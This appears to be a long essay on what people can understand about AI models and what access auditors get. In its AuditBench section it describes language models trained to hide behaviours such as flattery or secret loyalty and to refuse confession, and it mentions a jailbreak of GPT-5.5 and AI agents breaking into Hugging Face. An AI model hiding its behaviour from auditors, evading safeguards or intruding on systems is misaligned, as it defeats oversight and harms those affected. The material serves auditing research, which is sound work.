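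This supports Trout's warning that the sense of understanding is a poor guide, though, as Hase and Bansal point out, ratings and accuracy may still be weakly linked. It doesn't measure the illusion of understanding directly, because the students rated the explanations rather than their own understanding, and did so without finding out how well they had done. To measure the illusion, a researcher would ask people how well they understand a model, have them explain it or predict its outputs, and then ask again. A lower second rating would show that they had overestimated their grasp.

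Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found a different mismatch. In their first experiment, people who saw the two weights were a quarter of a point more confident, on a five-point scale, that the model was right than people with the hidden eight-feature model, but their own price estimates were no closer to its predictions. The difference in confidence is weak evidence because it did not reappear in the second experiment. It also concerns trust in the model, which people can have without feeling that they understand it.

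People can also misread a model that seems easy. Sokol and Vogt report a study by Bell and colleagues in which people were asked to name a decision tree's most important feature. They tended to pick the one at the top, which may be wrong. Suppose a lender's tree first asks whether the applicant owns a home. A homeowner gets the loan if she has paid on time. Anyone else must have paid on time and also have savings. Home ownership comes first, but it affects the decision only for people who have paid on time and have no savings, which is one of the four combinations of the other two answers. Paying on time affects the decision in three of four. The tree has only three questions and hides nothing, but a reader who assumes that earlier questions matter more will give the wrong reason for many decisions.

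### Teaching grandmasters

All these experiments measure what people grasp after a short look at a model. People might grasp more if someone taught them the concepts they lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any human.

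They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity. Let *z* be the list of numbers that makes up this activity in one layer for a given position, and *v* a list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the position a score, *v* · *z*. The researchers looked for lists *v*, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that gave higher scores to the positions along AlphaZero's chosen line of play than to those along worse lines it had considered. (For plans that avoid something, the scores had to be lower.)

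Fewer than one in 50 candidate concepts passed the researchers' two filters. They first kept a concept only if they could teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not yet have it, which ruled out 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because patterns in AlphaZero's games did not describe them better than patterns in human games did.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first solved puzzles on three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

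| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to move a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, so that Black would push a pawn to drive it away, and only then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the defence of Black's king, which later made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

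The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. If the teaching had no effect and each of the ten changes was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, there would be eight or more gains about one time in 18. Schut and colleagues call the average gain statistically significant, but the standard error they give looks too small for these counts. They describe the study as only a proof of concept.

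The improvement could also have explanations other than chance. The later puzzles may have been easier, since the researchers divided the puzzles at random and each player solved only a few. The players may also have learned to look for strange moves in general, rather than learning any particular concept. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think it less likely with players who look for such moves all the time.

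The earlier version of AlphaZero learned better from examples of a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games, but the researchers did not make this comparison with people. A control group of four more grandmasters, studying AlphaZero's moves in random positions, could have helped to show how much of the gain came from the concepts.

Even in a sample this small, if one player really learned one concept, then people can learn some things that a network has learned and they had not found themselves. The study can't show whether ordinary players would learn anything. It also can't show how much of what AlphaZero learned is learnable by people, because the researchers had selected the concepts for being teachable.

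It is also hard to say what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles on one concept have in common. The players may have learned to recognise instances of something they could not define, which would be enough for grasp on Strevens's account. But they were trying to find good moves, so they may have learned more about chess than about how AlphaZero chooses a move.

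### What the experiments tested

Measured against the three-part test, the experiments were mostly about prediction.

| Experiment | Predicting outputs | Saying why | Saying what would alter the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Yes, for new flats | No | No |
| Hase and Bansal | Yes, for new and altered inputs | No, students only rated explanations | Partly |
| Hong and Roth | Yes, for altered questions | No, people gave reasons for their own guesses | Partly |
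| Schut and colleagues | Yes, for new positions | No, players commented on moves but got no score for it | No |

Hase and Bansal chose the change, and participants judged its effect. A refused loan applicant has the harder task of finding a change that would get her the loan. In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim had proposed a test of that task, in which people edit an input until the output changes. Hase and Bansal supplied the edits themselves because that was easier to do on a large scale.

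The missing tests would be easy to add for a simple model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could have asked participants why the model priced a one-bedroom flat at $1.5 million, or which change would lower the price by $350,000, and checked the answers against the formula. Bell and colleagues came closest when they asked which feature was most important, and people often got it wrong. With a large neural network, researchers could still test a proposed change by running the network to see whether the output changes. But they could not check people's reasons without a faithful explanation of the network's output, and often nobody has one.

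## What can be known about a model when access is denied?

People cannot study what a model's owner withholds, however good they are at following models. Suppose an auditor has all the skill and patience she needs, but the lender only lets her submit loan applications and read the replies. What she can learn from this query access depends on what each reply contains and what she already knows about the kind of model the lender uses.

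### Levels of access

An owner can open a model to outsiders to different degrees.

| What the auditor sees | What she can establish |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | How the model decides each case she submits, including cases no real applicant has brought |
| Outputs with probabilities | How close each case is to a different decision |
| Written reasoning | Which considerations a language model writes down before it answers |
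| Weights and internal activity | Which computations lead to an output, and what happens if she alters them |
| Training data and development records | What the developers trained the model on, which faults they already know about, and how the model changed between versions |

Probabilities can save a lot of queries. If a language model gives a particular one-word answer once in 10,000 tries, a tester who asks 100 times has about a 1% chance of seeing it, while the probabilities would show it on the first query. Written reasoning is easier to read than anything else on the list, but it helps only as far as it matches what the model computed, and it may not match. If the auditor has the weights, she can run the model herself as often as she likes without the lender knowing which cases interest her.

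Someone can have one of the later kinds of access without the earlier ones. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a risk report by the AI company Anthropic in 2025, the non-public evidence it received consisted of existing internal documents, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees. Conversely, anyone can download the weights of an openly published model, but the file doesn't include a history of the model's training.

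### Recovering a scorecard from outside

Suppose the auditor knows that the lender adds up points for ten yes/no answers, and that each reply shows the total. She first submits a form with ten "no" answers to find any points that everyone starts with. She then submits ten forms, each with "yes" to a different question, and subtracts the starting total from each result. These 11 queries give her every point value. Because there are 11 unknown numbers, she needs at least 11 queries unless she has other information about them.

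She still needs the pass mark. The lender has refused all 11 forms, the highest of which scored 25, and every possible total is a multiple of five. The lowest passing total is therefore one of the 15 values from 30 to 100, unless nobody can pass. With four more forms, each chosen to halve the remaining possibilities, she finds that it is 60. She can't tell whether the official pass mark is 60 or 56, because no form can score between 55 and 60.

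If the replies show only "pass" or "fail", the auditor can no longer recover the points. The lender could double all the values and the pass mark without changing any decision. It could also raise the value of question 2, on punctual payment, from 25 to 29. The other nine questions are all worth multiples of five, so a punctual applicant would still need at least 35 points from them. The two scorecards agree on all 1,024 forms, so the auditor cannot find out which one the lender uses, however many queries she makes.

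This makes no difference to an applicant who wants to know which answers to change, but it matters if the lender lowers the pass mark from 60 to 59. If question 2 is worth 25 points, every decision stays the same, but if it is worth 29, punctual applicants who earn 30 points elsewhere now get their loans. The auditor could not have predicted which would happen, even from a complete record of the old decisions.

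Knowing the general structure of the model still helps her when she sees only decisions. If she knows that a "yes" never lowers the score, she can infer from the refusal of the applicant who scored 55 that 32 possible forms would be refused: the applicant's own, with its five "yes" answers, and the 31 that change one or more of those answers to "no".

Without such knowledge, the auditor has to try all 1,024 forms, because any form she skips could be an exception. With 40 questions there are 2⁴⁰ forms, or about 1.1 trillion, which would take her about 35 years at 1,000 a second. For a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of just 20 fragments, too many for anyone ever to try.

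Someone who can see only a model's decisions can use random sampling to estimate how often her guess about its rule is right. Suppose she guesses the rule a model applies to a 40-question form, and her guess correctly predicts the decisions on 3,000 forms picked at random. If the guess were wrong on one form in 1,000, she would have had only a 5% chance of seeing no mistakes. She can therefore be fairly confident that her guess is right for at least 99.9% of forms.

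The remaining 0.1% may be over a billion forms, though, and they may follow a pattern. Suppose the lender reverses its usual decision for everyone who gives one particular combination of answers to 12 of the 40 questions. That combination appears on one form in 4,096, so a sample of 3,000 forms would miss it 48% of the time. The auditor would do better to choose forms she has reason to suspect, but she would need an idea of where to look, and the lender's developers are more likely to have one.

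### The same decisions from different programs

Even if the auditor tries every form, she learns only the model's behaviour. A program that looks up each decision in a table of all 1,024 gives the same replies as one that adds the points, so she could not distinguish them by querying.

A programmer who can see inside would notice the difference as soon as the lender wanted a change. To lower the pass mark from 60 to 55, the programmer would edit one number in the program that adds points, but 97 entries in the table. If the lender added an eleventh question, the points program would need one more value, whereas the table would need another 1,024 decisions, which someone would have to supply.

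An outsider can sometimes rule out one kind of program on practical grounds. A table for 40 questions would take up about 137 gigabytes even at one bit per decision, while a scorecard needs 41 numbers. An auditor who learns that the program fits into a few kilobytes therefore knows that it isn't a complete table. But to learn the file's size, she needs a little more access than observing the model's behaviour gives her.

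### Looking for something a model hides

Language models may behave normally in most conversations and badly in a few, which is similar to the combination of 12 answers above. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested which tools help an auditor find the bad behaviour.

The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly published language model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing the regulation of AI, or being secretly loyal to one country. For each behaviour, they trained some copies on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the copies not to confess, using a milder method for half and a stronger one for the rest. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models to audit.

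The auditor was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 word fragments, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if another language model judged at least one guess to be right. The researchers repeated each audit 16 times.

Three of the tools get around the target's training as a polite assistant. With *prefilling*, the auditor writes the opening words of the target's reply. With *text completion*, the target continues plain text that isn't formatted as a conversation. With *user persona sampling*, which Marks and colleagues introduced in 2025, the target writes what the user might say next. Each tool also had a version in which a helper model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the replies together.

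| Tool added to chat | Uses the target's internal activity? | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Any of the three tools without a helper | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion with a helper | No | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling with a helper | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | No | 51.6% |
| Altering internal activity to make the target more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

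The other tools that used internal activity did worse than the best tools that didn't use it. The five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on targets that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. They made hardly any difference on targets that had learned from conversations.

These results depend on more than access. With text completion, the auditor had the same access with or without the helper, but it succeeded far more often with the helper. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools turned up accurate clues that the auditor failed to use. Sometimes it hardly used the tool, sometimes it could not separate the clues from noise, and sometimes it had the right evidence but did not think of the right hypothesis.

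Outsiders still have good reason to want further access. Prefilling and text completion count as "black-box" tools because they do not use the weights, but a customer with an ordinary chat window can't use them, and a company can withhold them. The helper's advantage largely disappeared on the targets that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. None of the tools showed the auditor the training data, and anyone who had seen the 40,000 documents could have read what the hidden behaviour was.

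Access to training data would be less decisive with real models, because that data seldom describes their faults. The internal tools may also have scored low partly because the auditor, Haiku, is one of Anthropic's smaller models. A specialist in reading neural networks might learn more from the same internal activity.

### Is query access enough for an audit?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, hold that it is not. The case for access to the inside involves three things an auditor might want to do:

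- She may want to find inputs that make the model misbehave. With the weights, she can calculate which small change to an input pushes the output furthest in a given direction. With queries, she has to find it by trial and error.
- She may want to know how the model arrives at an output, and as the two programs for the loan form show, behaviour does not settle this.
- She may want to know what a model could do if it stopped refusing. A model that declines to help with a cyberattack may still have the knowledge, and a short round of further training can bring it out. That matters if thieves might steal the weights and do the same.

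*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of evidence in AI audits, argues that audits need at least query access, because it works for any kind of model, carries fewer risks than stronger access, and lets the auditor try new cases. The paper adds that the results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice.

That guarantee covers only the cases that the auditor tries. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative about other settings. The guarantee also fails if the company later releases a different version. The British government's AI Security Institute needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI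 claimed to have fixed this, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly test whether the final version was safe.

The two papers are compatible, since query access can be necessary without being enough. Whether it is enough depends on what the auditor has to show. She can prove that a lender treats homeowners better than tenants by finding one pair of forms that differ only in the answer to question 3 and get different decisions. But she might have to try all 550 billion pairs to prove that a network with 40 inputs *never* treats two such people differently. Query access therefore works well for finding faults but poorly for ruling them out. Full access improves her chances of ruling them out but doesn't guarantee success, because for some networks even a computer with all the weights could not answer the question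 in a reasonable time.

AuditBench is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, even though the internal tools did worse. It compared only a few existing tools, all used by one auditor. The position requires only that queries fall short in some audits, and AuditBench contains many such audits.

### Why owners refuse

Companies give three main reasons for keeping outsiders away from their models: trade secrecy, security and privacy.

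A lender may have learned how much each answer should count only by making bad loans for years. If a rival can copy the resulting model with 11 queries, the lender has paid for research that benefits its competitors, and other lenders will have less reason to do such research. AI companies have the same worry on a larger scale. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they fear that evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals.

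The best argument for trade secrecy in AI is about safety rather than money. When Anthropic withheld evidence about what was speeding up its research, its co-founder Sam McCandlish gave commercial sensitivity as one reason. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his other reason, that publication could show others how to go faster and so make the risks worse. Outsiders cannot easily check such a claim. Someone with experience of these negotiations told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk.

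Security is the strongest reason for not publishing the weights of a dangerous model. A company can change an online service when it discovers a fault, but it cannot recall a file that people have copied. Auditors can train a model further to find out what it could do, but a criminal could use the same training to obtain a model with those dangerous abilities. Even giving officials access carries some risk. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that when the European Commission was discussing access to advanced models in May 2026, journalists asked how it would keep them out of the wrong hands, and a spokesman offered no specifics.

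Unlike trade secrecy, which protects the lender, privacy protects people who are usually not party to the dispute. Earlier applicants gave the lender their records to get a loan, and did not agree to let strangers study them. Removing names does not always protect these applicants. Suppose the lender reports average savings of $4,000 for its 50 applicants in a village, then $4,100 after one more person applies. Anyone who knows who applied last can work out that she has 51 × $4,100 − 50 × $4,000 = $9,100 in savings.

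All three reasons are stronger arguments against publication than against giving access to a few people the owner has vetted. An auditor can examine a dangerous model on the company's own computers, sign an agreement not to work for a rival, and take away only her results, leaving the loan records behind. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that it cannot make everything public, so it will give outside evaluators deep access and let them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. The public then has to rely on these evaluators' reports about material it has not seen.

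### What the law lets regulators see

Until August 2026, the European Commission depended on companies to give it access to their models. In May, OpenAI offered it access to a new cybersecurity model. By then the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about the company's Mythos model, and the Commission's spokesman would not speculate about whether access would follow.

On 2 August the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, which are used in chatbots and many other products. It can request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, and the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market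 (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. Some requests, reportedly sent to developers of some of the most advanced models, concerned safety, security and independent evaluations. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can then conduct its own evaluation of a model.

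Access to a model includes the practical means to study it as well as permission, so a regulator with permission may still be limited in what it can find out. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluations has 36 people, which is few for an industry with dozens of providers.

Members of the public gain less from these powers. Providers must publish a summary of their training content, which could be more informative than what they have volunteered. In December 2025, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* found OpenAI unclear about exactly how it had acquired the data for two of its models. The company had said only that the data came from public sources, partners, users and human trainers.

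### Promised access and actual access

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, both companies and several others signed an accord at the White House, agreeing to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. None of these promises is legally binding.

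Anthropic has done the most to keep its promise. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October the company gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and internal tools, broadly like those its own risk teams have. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customers' data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture.

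METR is the only organisation with this much access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said assessors would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including saved versions of models, source code, training data and conversations with staff. The separate agreements are narrower than this list suggests.

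| Organisation | What it will examine at OpenAI | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models and data |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for misbehaviour | Six weeks, and no publication of results about internal models |
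| Goodfire | The internal activity of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve a team's members and choose which employees they may speak to. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the four organisations good choices and welcomes the agreements, but says the agreements do not fulfil Altman's pledge. For example, the assessors cannot read the company's internal chat, and none has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

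The second criticism seems right, because an employee who suspects a problem can follow it from one project to the next, while an assessor with an agreed scope cannot look beyond it. The agreements may still produce more knowledge than a vague promise of full access would. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasizes the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI refuses to show Apollo evidence relevant to a conclusion, readers can at least find out that something was withheld. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise states in advance what Transluce's staff will examine and under which conditions.

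A shortage of time also limits access. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers who investigated had six days on OpenAI's premises and so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to other AI agents.

Developers can also limit what evaluators publish about what they see. Two people told Reuters that as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. Under the October agreement, Anthropic can't veto METR's publications, but it can require METR to remove information in certain narrow categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

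METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from a project that predates the embedded arrangement, shows the effect of such removals. Anthropic let METR study internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interview its researchers to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's work. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder for others to check.

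People who read only a public summary can come away with a different impression from those who see the evidence. Anthropic's public report of August said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. According to the consultant Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought that the models had plausibly crossed the company's threshold for an early warning.

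## Are grasp and access separate limits?

When Anthropic redacted evidence in METR's report, it limited what readers could find out. Many readers might also have struggled to interpret the missing figures, in which case restoring the figures would have taught them little. Helping such readers requires knowing whether access or grasp is limiting what they understand.

### Changing one thing at a time

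One way to test whether grasp and access are separate limits is to change one and leave the other alone. Suppose a person gets more information about a model but no extra time, training or tools. If she then does better on the three-part test of understanding, a lack of access was limiting her. If she instead improves when given more time, training or tools but no new information, the limit was her grasp.

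The table applies this test to the four loan models, for an ordinary applicant who wants to understand their inner workings.

| Case | More information only | More time, training or tools only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published scorecard | No gain, since she already understands it | No gain | No gain |
| Secret scorecard | Gain | No gain | Gain |
| Large network with published weights | No gain, since she already has the weights | Gain, if suitable tools exist | Same gain as from tools alone |
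| Large network behind a query service | No gain | Little or no gain | Gain, if suitable tools exist |

In the last row, neither change helps the applicant by itself, so the test detects no limit, although she faces both. To correct this, the test should also count grasp or access as a limit if improving it would help her once the other had improved.

Another difficulty arises when nobody has invented the tools needed to understand a network. Nothing anyone can give the applicant will then help, and we can identify the limit only by elimination. If she has all the information and still doesn't understand the network, she lacks grasp. Müller uses the term "deep opacity" for the extreme case in which even the analysts could not possibly know what a system might do.

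It can also be unclear whether something counts as information or as help. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that her low savings counted most against her. If she had only a refusal letter, she could not have worked this out, so the lender has given her access. But if she had already downloaded the network's weights, which contained the answer, the lender has helped her grasp what she had. The same sentence can therefore remove either limit, depending on whether the information she already had was enough to derive it.

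### Where other authors draw the line

Burrell separates secrecy, technical illiteracy and the scale of algorithms because the form of opacity determines which technical or non-technical solutions could prevent harm. For example, a law can end secrecy and a course can teach people the technical skills they lack, but neither addresses opacity caused by a network's size.

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) compares her list with a shorter one by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. Rudin distinguishes models so complex that they are opaque to everyone from proprietary models, which are opaque only to people without the owner's access. Rudin's distinction is close to the one between grasp and access, but it doesn't cover an applicant who can't read a program that any programmer could follow.

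Burrell's account does cover her case, but "illiteracy" is too narrow a word for all that can go wrong on the person's side. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, whose examples are mostly military, points out that practical human limits need not be a kind of illiteracy. An officer might be able to follow a program's reasoning in an afternoon but have only ten seconds to act on its advice.

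Facchini and Termine classify opacity by what a person fails to understand. Access opacity concerns the system itself, link opacity concerns the world it models, and semantic opacity concerns the meaning of what the system has learned. A network's weights are the values that kept its errors low in training, so they don't have meanings by definition, as the symbols in a system of explicit rules do.

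Secrecy, lack of skill and complexity can reasonably be grouped under access opacity, because what a person doesn't understand is a separate question from why she doesn't understand it. For example, she may not know what a network's internal activity means because its engineers found out and told nobody, or because nobody has managed to find out. Both cases are semantic opacity, but only the engineers' secrecy is a limit of access.

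The drawback is that a regulator can't tell from the term "access opacity" what to do about it. Facchini and Termine also list lack of skill twice, as a cause of both access opacity and semantic opacity. They hold that their three forms of opacity are logically independent, meaning none is necessary or sufficient for another, but that one can cause another in practice. For example, someone who can't study the learned model will have trouble finding out what its parts mean.

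Mann and colleagues give the longest list of sources and the most specific remedies. The last column of the table shows which limit each of their eight sources involves, according to the test above.

| Source of opacity | Example | Some suggested remedies | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | A network with millions of parameters | Simplify the model or the explanation | Grasp |
| Foreign representation | A network that responds to patterns people find meaningless | Match the patterns to human concepts, or invent new ones | Grasp |
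| Missing skills and knowledge | A layperson who cannot program | Education, or explanations for that audience | Grasp |
| Missing tools | No software to display what a program does | Develop the tools | Grasp |
| Lacking resources | Too little time, money or computing power | Provide more, or use a method that needs less | Either |
| Epistemic dependence | A programmer who relies on code she cannot assess | Work with other experts, or defer to them | Usually grasp |
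| Lost knowledge | An old program that nobody can maintain | Reverse engineering, replacement, better records | Either |
| Intentional concealment | A secret credit score | Laws, open-source software, whistle-blowing | Usually access |

Two sources of unintelligibility can involve either limit, depending on the situation. An auditor with too little time to read a file lacks grasp, but one who can't afford the fee for each query lacks access, which includes the practical means to obtain information. Similarly, a company may have an old program's code but nobody who can read it, or it may have lost the code.

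Mann and colleagues also suggest a procedure for finding the source of opacity. One first asks whether somebody is hiding the system on purpose, and then whether the relevant experts find it opaque. If they don't, laypeople probably lack the skills, knowledge or tools to understand it. If they do, the cause must be something that affects experts too, such as complexity.

The procedure is sensible, but it is hard to apply when the system is hidden. Outside experts cannot say whether they would understand a model they have never seen, so only the owner's staff can answer the second question, and they may have reasons not to answer honestly. A system can also have several of these sources at once, as Mann and colleagues stress.

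Beisbart (2026) offers a choice between using "opacity" as an umbrella term for many difficulties and reserving it for one problem that explains them. If two different limits can leave an applicant with equally little understanding, the umbrella term seems safer.

### Both failures, or either?

Durán and Formanek combine both limits in one definition of opacity. They treat the relevant elements of a process as the steps of a justification for its result, and call the process opaque to an agent who "doesn't have access to and can't survey" all of these steps. An agent can survey a justification if it is finite and she can check it in a finite time. How much time is reasonable depends on the agent.

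Read literally, the "and" means that a model is opaque only if both failures occur. A network with published weights would then not be opaque, because anyone could obtain every step, even if checking them took several lifetimes. Any company could therefore end its model's opacity by publishing the model. The secret scorecard would not be opaque either, if "can't survey" means that the applicant couldn't check the points even if she had them. Of the four loan models, only the network behind a query service would count as opaque.

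Durán and Formanek probably don't intend this. They introduce access and surveying as two ways to fail to know a step, and note that even an agent with full access would usually be unable to check everything. Their definition of *essential* opacity also has a different form. Let *A* mean that the agent has access to all the steps and *S* that she can survey them. The basic definition, taken literally, is "not *A* and not *S*". The essential one says that "*A* and *S*" is impossible for the agent, so it is met if either is impossible.

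A failure of either access or grasp should be enough for ordinary opacity too. An applicant who can't see the points, or can't follow them, can't say why the lender refused their application.

Durán and Formanek also use "failure of access" in an unusual sense. In their examples nobody withholds anything. The computer produces and discards the steps too fast for the agent to keep up, or her memory is too small. If a written log would solve her problem, she lacked information, which is a problem of access in the sense used here. If she has the log but can't keep enough of it in mind, the problem is her grasp. Schliesser avoids the issue by asking only whether the responsible person can survey the steps in time. His version correctly counts the secret scorecard as opaque, since nobody can survey what they can't see, but it doesn't distinguish cases that need disclosure from cases that need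 a better explanation.

Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2022), in *Reasoning about algorithmic opacity*, use an explicit "or". An algorithm is opaque to anyone who lacks a justification for its input, its procedure or its output. They illustrate this with a network that recognises faces:

- The user may not know which images the designers trained it on.
- She may not understand the operations that its hidden layers perform.
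- She may know that two photographs show the same person when the network's output is that they don't.

Not knowing the training images is usually a limit of access, and not understanding the operations is a limit of grasp. The disagreement about the photographs does not seem to be a form of opacity, since an applicant can follow every line of a scorecard and still be sure it gave the wrong answer.

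In *A logical approach to algorithmic opacity*, Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero (2023) keep the three conditions and apply them to a program that looks for dogs in photographs by checking head shape, nose shape and whisker length. A user submits a picture of a cat whose head shape matches a dog's. She may lack a justification for the input because she is unaware that the program checks heads, or because she is convinced that no cat's head could match a dog's. Telling her what the program checks solves the first problem, but solving the second requires her to give up a mistaken belief. The "or" in the definition lets a single condition cover both limits, so the definition can't distinguish between them.

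### Three cases near the border

Lacking expertise is usually a limit of grasp. An expert knows things that a layperson doesn't, but these are mostly general facts about programming or statistics, which are in any library. If a lender publishes its code and the applicant can't program, a course would help her and more documents about the model would not, so the limit is her grasp. If the lender had written the code in a private language and only its staff had the manual, the limit would be access, because she would be missing the manual. Mann and colleagues describe a case in between. Many businesses still run programs in COBOL, a language from the 1950s, and hold every line of the code, but the last generation of COBOL programmers is retiring, so knowledge that was once common is becoming hard to obtain.

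Either limit can make data unreadable. Facchini and Termine note that developers usually can't reverse the conversion that prepares raw data for training a deep network. Suppose the lender publishes its old applications as rows of ten zeros and ones, with no column headings. If the lender withholds the headings, the limit is access. If it publishes them in a separate file that the applicant doesn't know how to combine with the data, the limit is grasp.

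But suppose the lender recorded only each applicant's total. Because 97 forms score 55, nobody can recover the answers behind a recorded 55, however skilled they are. Disclosure can't remove this limit of access, because the lender doesn't have the answers either. A law would have to require the lender to keep better records from the start. Facchini and Termine describe a similar loss when a system learns in an open environment such as the web, where it is practically impossible to establish afterwards which data influenced the system.

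Finally, an owner can disclose so much that people can't find what matters. If the lender published its scorecard on one page of a million-page archive, an applicant who spent ten seconds on each page, without stopping to sleep, would need nearly four months to get through it. She would have the information, and more time or a search tool would help her find it, so by the test her limit would be grasp. But she would be no better off than if the lender had disclosed less.

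Mann and colleagues treat this as a form of complexity, or as concealment if the owner does it on purpose. The archive fits both descriptions, because the test identifies what is stopping the applicant, not who is to blame. The lender has exploited the limits of her grasp to keep her from understanding.

It need not do so on purpose. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on AI governance, uses "complexity opacity" for systems whose components may each be comprehensible but whose volume overwhelms the institution reviewing them. A regulator can solve this by adding staff, but an applicant on her own can't. The case also shows that the test needs a more precise variable than the amount disclosed. In the house-price experiments, people who saw eight weights predicted the model worse than people who saw none.

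### When having the code is no better than running it

A lender might want applicants to run its scorecard at home without learning the points. If the scorecard has ten yes-or-no questions, the lender can give them a program that looks up the decision in a list of all 1,024. Applicants can read all the code, but they can't learn anything from it that they couldn't have learned by submitting forms. With 40 questions, the list would be impractically long, so the lender would need another method.

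Cryptographers study such methods as *program obfuscation*. An obfuscator is a program that rewrites another program so that it gives the same outputs but is "unintelligible" in some precise sense. Programmers also obfuscate code informally, and hold contests in it. One winning entry from 1998 translated between ordinary text and Morse code, and its source code looks like random punctuation. But a patient reader may still be able to work out what baffling code does.

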